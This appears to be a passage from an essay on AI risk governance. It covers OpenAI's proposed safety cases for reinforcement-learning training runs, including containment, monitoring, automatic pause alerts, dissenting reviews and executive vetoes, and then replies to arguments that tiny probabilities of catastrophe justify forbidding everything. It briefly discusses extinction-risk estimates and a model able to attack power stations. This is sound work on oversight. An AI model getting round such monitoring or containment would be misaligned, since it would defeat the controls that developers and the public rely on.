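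On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The harm from the Hugging Face attack had occurred before any release, which was a clear reason to start this early. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called this an aspiration because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to predict.

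The proposed case has to cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use inside or outside the company. The guidelines also call for an alert system that can automatically pause a training run before it does harm.

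According to a Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague outside the team that wrote the case must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws and assesses the risk independently. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If someone finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect.

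The veto works like a hard limit because a majority of executives can't outvote a colleague who finds the risk unacceptable. But all the executives work for a company that loses money when training stops. The dissenting report gives them better arguments but doesn't change that incentive, so outside auditors would need the power to do more than read the documents.

OpenAI has since put part of the proposal into practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety cases as a process the company has introduced, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to public release. The company also considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. That restriction may be more useful than a long argument about a model's intentions, because engineers can test it directly.

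David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, also compares AI with older industries. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he wants laboratories to have the redundancy of nuclear plants and busy airports. He argues that rules will not be enough without a more careful culture. A safety case can't create that culture, and a company in a hurry can write a safety case as a formality.

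### Tiny chances of enormous harm

A critic can object that an organisation that takes catastrophes seriously will have to forbid everything. The critic might claim, without evidence, that the invoice agent has a 1 in a billion chance of setting off events that kill all 8 billion people. At $10 million per life, the expected harm is $80 million, hundreds of times what the agent saves each year, and nobody can prove that the chance is smaller. The same claim would rule out the company's old payment software. If an organisation found a way to dismiss the claim, the critic could name a larger harm.

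The plausibility test excludes this scenario because nobody can write down credible steps from a paid invoice to human extinction. The critic's arithmetic also assumes that the probability stays the same as the claimed harm grows. If every tenfold increase in harm made the harm 100 times less likely, larger claims would add less and less to the total. This reply is weaker against a new danger, which may not have documented steps either.

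A second reply is to compare deployment with the alternative. If we have no reason to think the agent is more likely than clerks to lead to extinction, the speculative risks cancel out and only the ordinary ones matter. The speculative risks don't cancel out for a model that can break into power stations, because it gives attackers an ability they would otherwise lack. Refusing to release the model may also leave defenders without help. But the developer has options between releasing it now and never releasing it, and should compare release today with release after six more months of work on safeguards.

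The third reply is to ignore any probability below a fixed threshold, such as 1 in 100 million. This stops the critic's argument, but somebody can get around the threshold by splitting one risk into many small ones. A thousand routes to disaster, each with a chance of 1 in a billion, would all fall below the threshold, but together they add up to about 1 in a million. The threshold therefore has to apply to the total risk. Even then, it seems strange to ignore a risk of extinction just below the threshold while spending heavily to prevent one just above it.

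Together these replies defeat the objection when the probability is made up, but they don't justify dismissing every argument about catastrophe. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI safety institute, puts the chance of human extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50%, according to The News International. No test can confirm that estimate, and many experts would give a much lower one, but it isn't tiny. Anyone who disagrees has to explain which steps in the argument are unlikely.

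### Do limits hide the same guesses?

A defender of expected loss can make the opposite objection, that a hard limit still puts a price on the harm but hides it. In the clinic's case, version A would have been the best choice if exposing a psychiatric record cost less than about $33,000, and version C if it cost more than $325,000. By choosing B, the clinic has acted as though the cost is between those two amounts, without discussing whether that range is right.

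The clinic also needs an estimate of each version's failure rate to know which ones meet the limit. Whoever sets a capability threshold has to make a similar judgment about the probability and severity of harm to decide that models below it are safe enough.

The objection is correct that limits don't remove guesswork, but they can change who makes the guess and when. A manager who can trade privacy for profit may lower her estimate of the harm each time a more profitable version appears. A limit fixed in advance keeps her from reopening the question. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the limits remain value judgments, so they want the operator to publish them with reasons and not to set them alone.

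Frontier developers have only part of this advantage. A company that makes a holistic judgment after training a model already knows what a delay would cost, and a company that writes its own policy can relax it when competitors get ahead. The clinic would also be tempted to loosen its limit if it reviewed the limit after seeing that version A earned $1.50 more per request. To prevent this, it could ask a regulator or its patients' representatives to set the limit before it compares the versions, and give them the final say on any change.
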